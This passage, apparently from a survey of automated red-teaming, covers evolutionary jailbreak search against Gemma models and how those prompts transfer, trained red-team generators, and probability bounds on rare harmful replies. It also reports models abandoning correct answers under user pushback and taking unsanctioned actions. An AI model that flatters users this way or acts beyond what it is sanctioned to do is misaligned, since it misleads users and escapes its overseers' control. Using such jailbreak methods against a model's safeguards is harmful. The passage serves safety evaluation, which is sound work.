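The definition of failure can also change how well prompts seem to transfer. Mitra used evolutionary search, not reinforcement learning, to find prompts that got past the safeguards of four generations of Google's Gemma models, running the search three times per model. Each set of prompts was then replayed on the other generations, as in the transfer table for driving systems. The table leaves out Gemma 2, which failed on 19.0% of the prompts made for it. "Plain prompts" are the 400 requests the search started from.

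| Tested model | Harmful replies, own prompts | Harmful replies, other generations' prompts | Harmful replies, plain prompts | Any non-refusal, other generations' prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 21.3% | 4.7–7.9% | 5.2% | 49–52% |
| Gemma 3 | 33.7% | 4.5–6.7% | 11.3% | 44–46% |
| Gemma 4 | 12.3% | 1.4–2.8% | 4.6% | 14–18% |

The first version of the paper counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as a success, which made transfer look 6 to 16 times as high as under the stricter definition. Under that definition, hardly anything transfers. Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 did better on the other generations' prompts than on the plain ones. For Gemma 1, at most about 17% of the search's effect carried over, by the formula used earlier for AdvSim. These comparisons are rough because the plain prompts may have a different mix of topics.

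Judge errors explain only a small part of the drop. If only 74% of the Gemma 3 replies judged harmful were actually harmful, its rate of harmful replies to its own prompts would still be about 25%. Chance also affects the results. The success rate for cybercrime was 11%, 81% and 50% in the three runs against Gemma 2, so a single run is weak evidence about a model.

Running a trained generator on a new model seems to work better than replaying recorded tests, as one would expect from the driving results. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) trained a program to choose which instructions to combine into a prompt, then ran it on a different model without retraining. The program kept 86% of its success rate on the original model in one case (31.2% compared with 36.3%) and 98% in another. These percentages don't account for what an untrained generator would achieve,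 so they overstate how much of the learning transferred. The transferred programs beat an existing method, WildTeaming, in every comparison.

Some recorded prompts may transfer well too. *AutoRed* (2025) reports that prompts made against open models had high success rates when replayed on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and describes transfer from some earlier methods as poor. *GPT-Red* (2026) trains one generator against several models and replays its prompts on versions held out of training. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) lists as future work the question of when failures in one model are evidence about another. Mitra's results are one more reason to run a fresh search on each new version.

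### Failures in ordinary conversations

Most of this research concerns people who try to defeat a model's safeguards. Huang and colleagues also studied two failures that can affect any user. The model may abandon a correct answer because the user disputes it, or fail to use information from earlier in the conversation. With a few thousand queries to the tested model, their generators reached average success rates of 45% on the first task, 19% on the second, and 77% on a third that involved safeguards. Fixed test conversations found few failures or none.

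Their first attempt at longer conversations collapsed in a new way, with the generator sending the same message every turn and the tested model repeating itself in reply. A penalty for reusing words between turns solved this. They also had the generator state a strategy before writing each message, to encourage variety.

For the first task, a program could look for the words "I made a mistake" after a correct answer. This rule is precise, but a generator could satisfy it by asking the model to repeat the phrase, so someone still has to read the conversations.

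*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes SURF, which starts from a written description of a failure, such as ignoring an instruction or contradicting the user without reason. SURF searches over attributes of prompts and concentrates on the combinations that most reliably cause that failure. An engineer can read and judge a set of attributes, just as they can a driving manoeuvre chosen from a short list.

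### Bounding the chance of a rare reply

Serious failures in ordinary use can be so rare that a generator gets no reward to learn from. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, trains "investigator agents" to look for them. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, 2025) describes training such an agent in stages. The agent first learns to guess which prompt produced a given reply, then improves through reinforcement learning, and further rounds steer it towards prompts that earlier rounds missed. The paper reports an 85% success rate at eliciting hallucinations, though here too a language model judged whether each hallucination had occurred.

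If a prompt draws a harmful reply once in 1,000 attempts, there is a 98% chance that 20 attempts will produce none. Rewording the prompt might double the risk without visibly changing the reward. Transluce addresses this with the propensity bound, which Schwettmann describes in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* as a smoother reward that uses replies from a separate proposal model.

A simple bound of this type works as follows. Let p(y) be the chance that the tested model gives reply y to a certain prompt, and q(y) the chance that the proposal model does. If the proposal model produces only replies that show the behaviour, then

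log(chance of the behaviour) ≥ average of log(p(y) / q(y)), with y drawn from q

The ratio is an importance-sampling weight, and the inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. Suppose the tested model has two harmful replies, with probabilities 0.0006 and 0.0004, for a true total of 0.001. If the proposal model picks each half the time, the bound is √(0.0012 × 0.0008), or about 0.00098. If it always picks the first, the bound is 0.0006. When a new wording doubles both probabilities, the bound also doubles, so the generator can learn from this change before the tested model has itself produced a harmful reply.

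The calculation requires the tested model's exact probabilities, whereas a driving generator needs only observations of the car's behavior. Transluce applied its method to models with public weights, including Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek-V3. In its summary on 3Blue1Brown's recruitment page, *3b1b Talent*, Transluce reports that the agents found models encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts.

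*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) takes a more direct approach for one fixed prompt, searching the tree of possible replies and adding up the probabilities of the harmful ones it finds. If it finds three harmful replies with probabilities of 0.0004, 0.0002 and 0.0001, the risk is at least 0.0007, regardless of how the search found them. Both methods still depend on correctly judging which replies are harmful.

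### No agreed distribution of prompts

These bounds measure how often a model gives a harmful reply to a particular prompt. The model's failure rate in use also depends on how often people send such prompts.

Testers can estimate these frequencies for highways from traffic recordings, but there is no agreed equivalent for language models. A coding assistant and a companion app receive very different prompts, and the mix changes as people find new uses. Schwettmann acknowledges that the situations her agents learn to create don't map onto real-world likelihood. She suggests measuring behaviour on real user data where available, and building realistic simulated users to compare models. Simulated users have the same problem as the naturalistic driving model, since someone has to show that they behave like real users in the rare conversations that matter.

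People also disagree about how to define some failures. Schwettmann gives the example of sycophancy, roughly, telling users what they want to hear. Two teams with different definitions could correctly report different failure rates for the same model on the same conversations.

Testers can still learn what makes a failure more likely. *Propensity Inference* (2026) varied 12 features of the situation independently across 11 simulated environments and collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature changed the chance that a model would do something unsanctioned. This answers the criticism, cited in the paper, that such research relies on anecdotes and lacks proper controls. Testers don't need to know how common each situation is to make these estimates, but the estimates are averages over environments the researchers chose, and a feature's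 effect could differ elsewhere.
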